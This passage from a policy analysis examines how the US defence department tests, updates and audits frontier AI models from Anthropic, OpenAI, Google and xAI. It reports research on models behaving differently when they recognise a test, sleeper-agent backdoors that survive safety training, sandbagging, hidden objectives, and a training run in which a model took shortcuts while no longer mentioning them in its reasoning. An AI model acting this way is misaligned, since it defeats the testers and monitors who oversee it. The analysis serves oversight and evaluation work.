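| Can the developer see prompts? | No | Not stated, though OpenAI says it can verify that nobody crosses its red lines |
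| Can the developer change the safety software in use? | No | Yes |
| Are the developer's staff involved? | Only if the department lets them in | Yes, engineers and researchers with clearances |
| Who approves a new version? | The government and its cloud provider | Not stated |

OpenAI can update the classifiers that sit outside its model. It could tighten one overnight and block a request that worked the day before, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI presents this as a protection because it lets the company enforce its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without relying on a contract alone. To a commander in the middle of an operation, it looks a lot like the power that Michael accused Anthropic of having.

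The department's answer is that OpenAI accepted the any-lawful-use term and Anthropic didn't. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in the appeals court, suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic. It is sensible to worry less about a supplier that has agreed to your terms, but trust is a judgement about what a company will do. By its own description, OpenAI can still do more to a running system than Anthropic can.

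It's unclear how much of this OpenAI could use in practice. The contract language it published covers what the department may use the system for, but not who controls the safety software. thezvi noted that some people doubted whether a refusal by the software could stop the department, or whether the department would let OpenAI build one in. OpenAI's arrangement was also still a plan, since neither its models nor xAI's were running on classified networks in early March.

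One clear advantage of OpenAI's arrangement for the buyer is that if OpenAI discovers its model helps with something dangerous, it can add a filter within hours. Anthropic can't do this with Claude Gov because it lacks access to the deployed model, which also keeps it from meddling. If it discovers the same problem, it can only warn the department and start work on a replacement, and the department or a contractor would have to add any filter.

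Far less is public about Google and xAI. Their models are on GenAI.mil, and Grok has run inside the Maven Smart System. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, January 2026) described plans to integrate Grok across classified and unclassified networks. Neither the companies nor the department has made clear whether the military holds a static copy of these models or uses a service that the developer can adjust. It is also unclear who can read the prompts, who controls the filters and how much notice the department gets before a version changes. Another open question is who writes Grok's system prompt, which matters given what happened when xAI changed it in July 2025.

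### A replacement is a new model

When a company patches ordinary software, it changes some lines of code and leaves the rest, so a reviewer can compare the old and new code and read the differences. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one whole. The two sets of weights may differ in billions of places, and nobody can turn those differences into a list of changed behaviours. The department therefore has to rebuild much of its confidence in the model with each new version.

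A developer can still influence a static copy, mainly when a new version arrives. Harlow based his warning about undisclosed guardrails on this. According to Parloff, Judge Lin asked him whether drones were any different, since each shipment could contain software that made them self-destruct, and Harlow responded that the models are opaque. Lin was not persuaded, and wrote in her order that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected.

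Lin is right that any software supplier gets a new chance to change its product with every release. But Harlow is right that models are harder to inspect, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way an expert with enough time can read a drone's source code. Harlow's point arguably applies even more strongly to a supplier that can also make changes between releases.

The department can refuse new versions of Claude Gov, since nothing reaches its systems without approval, but the appeals court thought this solution unrealistic. In April the judges noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates, according to the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By September the majority had written that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic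 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### Keeping the old version or taking the new one

A frozen model is attractive because its users learn where it fails and work around it, and every month of use adds to the evidence about it. But it keeps its flaws, including those nobody had noticed when the department accepted it. An attacker who finds a prompt that tricks it can keep using that prompt unless someone adds a filter. Meanwhile, other countries' models improve. At the appeals hearing in May, the judges heard that AI in three months' time would be "totally different from the AI of today".

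A new model may fix these problems but also behave in ways nobody has tested. The best recent evidence of how much behaviour can change between models is Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful far more often than the older Opus 4.7 or the newer Mythos 5.1.

This result supports both sides. A customer who moved from Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5 would have ended up with a much more reckless model, and one who then froze Mythos 5 would have missed the improvement in Mythos 5.1. Opus and Mythos are different model lines, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show the effect of a version update. The change from Mythos 5 to 5.1 is a closer test, and it more than halved the rate. Comparable figures for successive versions of Claude Gov do not appear to be public.

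A customer also needs to know which version it is using. Whoever holds the weights can check this easily with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula derives from a file. They compute the hash when the model arrives and again at any later date. If the two strings match, the model in service is almost certainly the one that the testers saw, though the hash doesn't show what the weights do.

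When the developer runs the model, the customer gets a version name and the model's replies. The customer can check for changes by sending the same prompts every week and comparing the replies, but these vary by chance, so it needs many of them, and rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a new version does something dangerous on one suitable prompt in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 such prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 0.05. If a backdoor responds only to a particular trigger, any number of prompts without that trigger could fail to reveal it. The developer might also change the filters around the model without changing the version name.

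Technical remedies include hardware that signs a record of the software it is running. A contract could also require the developer to announce every change to the filters. OpenAI's description of its agreement mentions neither, but the department may still have one or both.

### The 30-day target

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, 2026, firmly favours replacing older models. Hegseth wrote in it that the department could not be working with models that were "months or years old". He directed CDAO to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that would let the department field the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that schedule was to be a primary criterion for future model purchases. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists the schedule among the strategy's "acceleration expectations".

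The word "enables" does not require the department to field every release within 30 days, so CDAO could build a fast supply line and still hold back a version that failed its tests. It is also unclear when the 30 days start for a government variant. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, only users in classified environments can get these models, so there is no public release to count from. If CDAO counts from the release of the commercial model, the developer has to train and deliver the variant within those 30 days. That could lead the department to use the commercial version instead, the kind that refused the CDC's prompts.

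Hegseth's other instructions add to the target's pressure for speed. He listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" that the department must eliminate when they slow fielding, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He asked for regular measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but did not specifically ask the department to measure how often a new model behaves worse than the one it replaced. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

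That last claim could well be true for some work. If a rival's planners have much better models, American planners using year-old ones may lose more from delay than from the occasional bad answer. Newer models also sometimes behave better, as Mythos 5.1 did. But Hegseth did not estimate either risk, and the balance between them must be very different for filling out a travel form than for drawing up a list of targets.

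### What 30 days would do to testing

As a hypothetical example, suppose the department has four suppliers, each supplier releases a new version every 60 days, and a full round of tests takes 90 days from release. The average number of versions under test is the number of suppliers times the days of testing, divided by the days between releases, or 4 × 90 / 60 = 6. The number stays at six if the suppliers space their releases evenly, but alternates between four and eight if all four release on the same day.

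For example, one supplier releases version 1 on day 0, version 2 on day 60 and version 3 on day 120. The department puts version 1 into service on day 90 and uses it until version 2 finishes its own tests on day 150. Users are therefore always one or two versions behind, with a model between 90 and 150 days old. Whenever T is greater than R, a version is already out of date when it enters service. Adding suppliers gives the testers more work but doesn't change this.

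Now the department imposes a 30-day limit. The simplest way to meet it is to stop testing on day 30. The number of versions under test drops from six to two, and users have the newest version half the time and are never more than one version behind. This is a real improvement, but it cuts testing time by two thirds. Any fault that takes longer than a month to find, such as one that only shows up in a long exercise, goes into service with the model.

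The testers could continue after day 30, while people use the model, and finish with version 1 on day 90. But version 2, released on day 60, would also enter service on day 90. The full results for each version would therefore arrive on the day the department retired it, so every model in use would still be undergoing tests. The findings could still lead the department to withdraw a version early, or help with version 2 if it had the same faults.

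Early access would preserve all 90 days. The developer would hand over each version 60 days before its public release, which in this example means delivering version 2 on the day version 1 goes on sale. The testers would again be testing six versions at a time. The developer would also have to leave the model unchanged for those two months, since changing the weights would cast doubt on the tests already done. Companies that earn most of their money from other customers may not want to wait that long, although the department could make early access a condition of purchase.

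Different limits for different uses would probably be better. A model that drafts travel forms could go out after 30 days, while the Maven Smart System kept its old version until the full tests were finished. The department would have to run two versions side by side and pay for the extra servers, but it could go back to the old one if the new one misbehaved. It can do this at any time with static copies, as long as its contract lets it keep them, but if the developer runs the service, the old version is available only until the developer shuts it down. The strategy does not forbid staggered fielding, but Hegseth asked for rapid model updates "across all echelons", which makes it harder for an office to argue that its use should wait.

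## What the government can learn by testing a model

Testing a model gives the Defense Department a record of what the model did with the inputs that testers chose, whether the tests last 30 days or 90. The fullest public account of this testing comes from the department's litigation with Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and outside cloud providers run security tests and independent evaluations on every new Claude model before it goes into operational use. The evaluators write prompts that imitate the model's intended work, then compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests or evaluations, and only responds to feedback and requests.

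The court's account leaves out how many prompts the evaluators use, what counts as a pass, how long the evaluation takes and whether any version has ever failed, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the examination is thorough. The account also covers only Claude, and nothing comparable appears to be public for Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok.

In June 2025 Claude also received authorisation for sensitive unclassified work, and a department agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. These checks cover the security of the servers and the company, and reveal very little about how the model will answer a question.

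### Who does the testing

The court attributes the government's share of the testing to the department as a whole. Two offices seem most relevant, and both are understaffed.

One is CDAO, which signed the 2025 agreements. Its chief has principal responsibility for the department's AI, including responsible use of it, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But as of February 2026, the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

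The other is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). For more than four decades it has overseen the tests that show whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and at most 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that affected the department's ability to get the best systems to troops quickly.

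Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the memo, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. DefenseScoop reported 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the memo. The civilian figures probably differ because its source counted people and GAO counted posts. For several reasons, the number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office therefore had about 3.0 programmes per civilian post before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026.

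GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, some of it in unfamiliar fields, and they thought weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops.

It is unclear how much the cuts to DOT&E affect frontier models. Even at full strength, the office may never have examined a chatbot that drafts policy papers, since that isn't a weapon system. The cuts matter most where a model becomes part of a weapon or a targeting platform, because DOT&E would normally give a second opinion on those systems and now has about half its former civilian posts.

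Congress has ordered a more systematic approach in its annual defence act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) required a team led by CDAO's chief to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures and documentation of how models were developed, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of the use. The deadline for setting up the team was June 1, 2026, and the framework is due a year later. The department has until January 1, 2028 to assess its major AI systems, a category limited to those with at least 500 users a year.

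The framework is therefore due almost 17 months after Hegseth set his 30-day target. A supplier that released a model every 60 days would produce about eight in that time. The law also puts the office that buys frontier models in charge of judging them. It requires many offices to join the team, but not DOT&E, although the defence secretary can add it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, called for rigorous testing. It gave the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency, acting for the defence secretary, 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods. The agencies may keep some of these methods classified, so a lack of published methods would not prove that they missed the deadline.

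Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum neither makes an office responsible for ensuring that models are reliable and controllable nor funds the work. This is slightly too harsh, since the memorandum does assign someone to write the testing methods. But their main point holds, because somebody also has to run the tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the Biden administration had routed voluntary testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body, and that the new approach brings it in-house. That change makes a shortage of testers inside the government more serious.

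### The dispute over the 2025 awards

Shanahan, the retired general, and Khlaaf, the safety engineer, complained in 2025 that the department had said almost nothing about testing. When DefenseScoop asked how the department had established that the four companies' models could be trusted, a defence official said it would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was using "risk management practices" throughout, but declined to elaborate.

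Shanahan called this a missed opportunity for the department to say that it would work with the companies to understand their testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He was happy for staff to experiment, but thought that operational use required both the companies' own test results and the government's ability to test the models independently. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their models' weights. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them.

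Khlaaf argued that proper testing and risk assessment take much longer than the department had spent before signing, and that the models would probably fail the usual thresholds for critical military systems. She also argued that even experiments carry risks, because a model trained further on military data can leak that data in its answers, and small errors in office work can build up until they affect an operational decision.

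The department can reasonably defend its timing, because it had bought prototypes and it makes sense to test a prototype after signing the contract that pays for it. Khlaaf accepts that some research contracts need no prior assessment, but she thought these were different because the announcement referred to critical national security challenges. The court record also weakens her conclusion that the models had clearly not been properly assessed, at least for Claude Gov, which the department had been using since March 2025. But the department has never supplied the evidence Shanahan asked for, and a statement that testing took place is much weaker evidence than the results.

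### What a clean run of tests proves

Behavioural testing is good at finding common faults. Mythos 5's fault in the simulated hacking exercise appeared in 82 percent of runs. Three runs would all miss a fault that frequent less than 1 percent of the time (0.18³ ≈ 0.006). A single bad result also proves that a model can behave that way.

A run with no failures is harder to interpret. Suppose that a model fails on any given trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible, set this probability to 5 percent:

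(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would produce no failures less than 5 percent of the time, so 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 percent. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and a person or a program would have to grade every answer.

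The rule concerns the average failure rate over the mix of prompts the testers used. A failure that occurs only under a rare condition can have almost no effect on this average. Suppose a model behaves badly only when a prompt contains a particular combination of details, which appears in one of every ten million prompts. The chance that 3,000 test prompts include that combination at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^3,000, or about 0.03 percent. Testers would need around 30 million prompts for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once.

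GenAI.mil's users can reach that number within months, so they might encounter a condition this rare a few times in that period without looking for it.

### How the bound fails

The rule of three depends on assumptions that tests of a general-purpose model rarely meet. In particular, the prompts are usually not independent. A team that needs 3,000 prompts may well write 100 scenarios and produce 30 variations of each by changing names and places. If the model handles one variation well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each extra variation adds less information than a new scenario would.

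A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variations per scenario and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 30 and r = 0.5, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to roughly 1.5 percent, or 15,000 failures in a million uses.

The trials must also resemble real use, because a model's reliability varies greatly between kinds of task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions and, when asked about things that don't exist, invented information up to 94 percent of the time. Those models are out of date, and newer ones may do much better. But a buyer can still change a model's average error rate greatly by changing the mix of questions.

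Anthropic's pre-release audits, for example, missed the recklessness that later appeared in its simulated hacking exercise. Repeating the same audits would probably not have helped, because they didn't include a situation that would trigger it.

A single request to an agent can lead to hundreds of actions. If a model makes a serious mistake on 0.1 percent of its steps and the mistakes are independent, a 200-step task has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one. An upper bound on the error rate for single answers is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on long tasks.

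The graders also have to notice the failures. If they catch only 80 percent of bad answers, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean trials rises only slightly, from 0.1 percent to 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125 percent. But this calculation assumes that graders miss failures at random, and they are more likely to miss plausible ones, such as an intelligence summary that leaves out an inconvenient report.

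### Models that recognise a test

The bound also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Few people would question this for a rifle or an image classifier, but a language model can pick up signs that a situation is artificial, and those signs can affect what it does.

Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models spot these signs. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one random test and one random real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance and 92 percent for a human baseline. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a concern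 because agents can do more damage.

Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from a user. In their tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. By altering this reasoning, the researchers showed that models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being tested than when they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

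Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model voiced suspicions of being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from the company's automated auditor. The figure excludes any suspicions the model did not voice. By February 2026, the problem was hindering outside testing. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research saw no clear case of egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment.

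The opposite mistake, taking real events for a test, can be just as dangerous. Mythos 5 made it when it took the real internet for a simulation. Training a model to behave well whenever it might be under test gives little protection if the model can also conclude that real events are only a test and don't count.

Unlike developers and academic testers, the department has the real prompts that its staff send. Anthropic, for example, cannot see them. Replaying these prompts to a new model gives it the exact context it would have had in use, so it cannot behave differently because of the test. This works well for questions and documents, but it is much harder for an agent because the testers must also reproduce every database and program the agent might use. A replay is also limited to situations that have already happened.

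### Simulated crises

Testers can't sample wartime conditions in advance, so researchers have used simulations. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalatory actions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the researchers varied which country was making the decision, the models often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

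An American planner would want to know about this bias but would find it very hard to notice in daily use, because nobody asks the same question on behalf of another country. Structured testing found it with few resources. All seven models are now old, so the figures can't be used to choose a model to buy today, but the method would work on any model that answers prompts.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. All-out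 nuclear attacks were rare.

The games don't show that these models would start a nuclear war. Each model played a fictional leader in what was fairly obviously a wargame, with no staff to consult and no population to protect. Human players also do things in wargames that they would never do in office. The sample is small, with twenty-one games among three models.

Payne's result on deadlines is more useful to a tester. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and never won. When games had a deadline, as real crises usually do, it became far more aggressive and won 75 percent of the time. A tester who ran only open-ended games would have concluded that the model was cautious, perhaps too cautious. Running thousands more of them would have made the tester more confident in that wrong conclusion.

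### Looking for hidden behaviour

In all these examples, the testers were looking for tendencies that nobody had tried to hide. A backdoor or a secret guardrail is harder to find.

The best-known early study, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (January 2024), used models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular detail, such as a certain year. This behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers then searched for prompts that provoked it and trained the models to behave well on those. Afterwards the search no longer provoked the behaviour, but the original detail still did, so a tester who relied on the search would have declared the problem fixed.

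These were older models that the researchers had altered themselves, so the study doesn't show how common backdoors are in commercial products. It does show that a clean result can be misleading. Work on detection since then has had mixed results:

| Study | What testers could do by prompting | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* | Question a model that had a hidden objective | The one team limited to prompts did not find the objective; three teams with more access did |
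| Taylor and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Compare models' scores to find those that deliberately underperformed | They could not reliably pick out models that convincingly imitated a weaker one |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), *AuditBench* | Use an automated investigator on 56 models with hidden behaviours | Success varied widely with how the models had been trained |

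*AuditBench* is the most encouraging study for a buyer without access to the weights, because its automated investigator did best with black-box tools, which send inputs and read outputs. The models it tested had 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and direct questions did not reveal them. The most effective tool used other models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model being tested. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but less.

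This seems to conflict with the 2025 audit, in which the team limited to prompts failed. That was only one team, so its failure is weak evidence about prompting in general. The kind of behaviour probably matters more. Black-box testing has a fair chance of finding a secret loyalty, because the loyalty is likely to affect many answers about the country concerned, and a tester who asks about enough subjects will come across it. As the calculation for a one-in-ten-million condition suggests, such testing has almost no chance of finding a behaviour tied to a single unusual phrase, which doesn't appear until somebody uses the phrase. Some methods for recovering such phrases exist, but they generally need access to the weights.

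The government could have used this research in court but did not. The district court observed that nothing in the record explained why the department's own tests would be insufficient to find hidden biases. However, the research would have applied equally to the other suppliers' models, so it would not have helped a case against one company.

### Testing in the real task, with monitoring in use

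The most practical reply is that the department needs to find the faults that cause most of the damage, which are usually common, rather than rule out every possible fault. Testers can try a model on the actual job and watch how it performs with a small group before releasing it more widely. Every week of use then adds far more trials than a laboratory could run, and those trials are representative by definition.

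This reply is right for most of what the military does with these models. If one fault occurs once in 1,000 prompts and another once in ten million, then over 30 million prompts the first appears about 30,000 times and the second about three times. The rare fault would have to be 10,000 times as harmful per occurrence to do the same total damage, and mistakes in travel forms or market surveys rarely differ that much. An analyst who catches a false citation can report it, and the department can warn other users or add a filter.

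In targeting, a difference of that size is quite possible. Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if the failure is a strike on the wrong building. If the cause is a backdoor, the average failure rate means very little, because an attacker can decide when to trigger it. The failure might never occur during a year of monitored use, then occur everywhere on the first day of a war.

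Even for ordinary faults, the government can't assume that anyone will monitor a model's outputs. Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts, so it might flag a suspicious request but might not notice a wrong answer to an innocent one. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, and four said that none of their requirements for it matched the department's principles for responsible AI. These ten selected cases can't be generalized to the 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February.

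Anthropic took seven months to find its fourth break-in, even with the full transcripts and a large staff of specialists. The department would be looking for subtler problems with fewer people. It could reasonably approve a model for staff work based on realistic tests and good monitoring. For a use in which one failure could kill people, a clean test record is not enough. The department would also need either evidence from inside the model's development or a safeguard that still works when the model fails.

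## What only the developer can show

A developer can choose how much outsiders see of how it made a model. Most customers can only send prompts and read replies, while an auditor with full access could sit with the engineers and read the records of the training runs. Each level of access in between can reveal something that lower levels can't.

| Kind of access | What a tester can do with it | What it adds |
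|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send inputs and read outputs | How the model behaves on the inputs the tester chose |
| Further training | Retrain a copy, then test it again | Abilities and behaviour that the model holds back when someone merely asks |
| Weights and internal activity | Run the model privately, and read or alter the numbers it computes on the way to an answer | Information the model uses but never writes down |
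| Training data and intermediate versions | Search what the model learned from, and test copies saved during training | When a behaviour began, and perhaps why |
| Logs and staff | Read the records of training runs and question the people who ran them | Mistakes and decisions that are hard to see in the model or its data |

The levels of access are only roughly ordered. Some developers let customers retrain a model through a paid service without releasing its weights, and an auditor could search the training data without having the model. Few outsiders have reached the higher levels. At the start of 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators rarely if ever had access to training data, internal activity or even basic documentation of how a developer had trained its model. Developers consider this information important for their own confidence in their safeguards.

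### What auditors did with more access

Further training can reveal abilities that a model hides by deliberately doing badly on a test. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging study, prompts did not reliably expose such models, but training them on a single correct example of the task brought out their full ability. The same training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model had been holding back.

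The best-known comparison of audit teams is by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to do whatever it believed would please the automated raters that score answers in later training. Three of the four teams succeeded, using a mixture of internal activity, training data and unusual prompts. Those three had both the weights and the data, and the fourth had neither. The result favours access in general, but it doesn't show which of the two a buyer should choose if it could negotiate for only one.

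*AuditBench* is better for comparing tools, because Sheshadri and colleagues ran the same automated investigator on the same 56 models with a different tool each time. The investigator got ten guesses at each hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best tool.

The text given to a chat model contains hidden markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The best tool removed these markers and gave the model raw text to continue, using many different openings written by a second model. A model that has learned to withhold a secret when answering as the assistant may reveal it when continuing a document. Commercial chat services usually add the markers themselves, so a buyer who accesses a model through one may be unable to use this tool, even though it counts as black-box.

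One of the tools that worked on the model's internals was meant to make it more honest. The researchers recorded the model's internal state during honest and dishonest responses and calculated the difference between the two. When the investigator asked a question, the tool added this difference to the model's internal state at one layer. Success fell to 22.3 percent, well below the rate with ordinary chat.

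How the researchers had planted the behaviour affected whether it was found more than most of the tools did. When they had trained a model on documents describing its behaviour, the best tool found the behaviour in more than 80 percent of runs. When they had trained it on example conversations and then trained it intensively not to confess, most of the tool's advantage disappeared. A clean audit is therefore much stronger evidence for some models than for others, and a buyer that doesn't know how the developer trained a model can't tell how much weight to give the result. The buyer has good reason to ask for training records even if it never plans to look inside the model.

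These results are a limited guide to frontier models. The tests used mid-sized open models with planted behaviours, and the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that sometimes guessed wrong even when it had the right evidence. A team of specialists would probably learn more from the models' internals, but the Defense Department would need to hire that team first.

### The refusal to share weights

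When DefenseScoop asked about the 2025 awards, an Anthropic official answered, "we do not share our model weights." Google, OpenAI and xAI did not respond. Shanahan, the retired general, said it would be "a big deal" if the companies had handed over their raw weights, because the government could then do much more than it can with access to the model alone.

With access to the weights, the department could retrain copies to check for hidden capabilities, build its own monitors of the model's internal activity, and run tests without revealing its concerns to the developer. Claude Gov already provides some of that privacy, because it runs as a static copy and Anthropic cannot see the prompts. The weights must be on the servers that run Claude Gov, but storing them on a contractor's servers doesn't give the department the right or the means to access them.

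Anthropic has obvious reasons to refuse to share its model's weights. A thief who copied them, or a customer who received them, could run the model for free and train away its refusals. Theft is less of a worry with the department, which keeps secrets better than most buyers, but it might still retrain the model for uses the company opposes.

The official instead offered evidence including "rigorous safety testing", certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and high rankings on public leaderboards. The certification covers how a company manages its AI work, not any particular model. The official also cited the MASK leaderboard as evidence that Claude hallucinates least, but MASK mainly measures whether models lie under pressure, not whether they get facts wrong. The department could at least rerun a leaderboard's tests itself.

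### A mistake in a training run

Training records can matter more than any of this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized the model for earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the test and does nothing else. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before it answered.

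The model could then avoid losing points either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

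Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start, and therefore about 126 at the end. It would have left 11 of the first 100 and 46 of the later 126 out of its reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning would miss about four times as many shortcuts as before. It would also catch slightly fewer, 80 instead of 89, and a tester could easily mistake that drop for progress. These numbers are rough because they combine two of Google's measures that may not count exactly the same thing.

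The run was small and did not lead to a production model, so no customer received the result. It shows how this kind of mistake works but not how often it happens. If a model like this had reached the Defense Department, testers there might have noticed that it took shortcuts without mentioning them, if they checked its solutions as well as its reasoning. But they would have had great difficulty finding the cause. They could have attributed the shortcuts to the training data, the difficulty of the tasks or the model's greater capability.

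Google could do better because it had a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. An outsider could not have learned this even from the whole training dataset, because the fault lay in how Google had set up the scoring. An auditor would have needed the settings of both runs, or an engineer who remembered them.

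Google treats the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy is sensible, but a buyer has to take Google's word that it follows it. Written reasoning can also become less useful in other ways. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

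Buyers also have reason to care about intermediate versions of a model, even though they never run them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from wider access, but it is right about the timing. Apollo also argues that a misaligned model inside the company could try to corrupt the training of its successor, which is the model the buyer gets. Nobody has reported a case of this in a model the military uses.

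### What the developer cannot see either

Even full access would not give the department a complete explanation of a model, because developers don't have one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms inside neural networks. The team now works mostly on research that should help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

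The reasons for the change make access to internals more valuable to a buyer. Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey expects that reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as this trend continues, and wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs some that translate this activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

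Even with the weights, the department would have a model that its own developer can only partly interpret. It would also have to rebuild or at least recheck such tools for every new version, since they depend on the particular weights. That would be hard to do within a 30-day target. So far, internals have probably been most useful for investigating after something has gone wrong, when researchers know which part of a transcript to examine.

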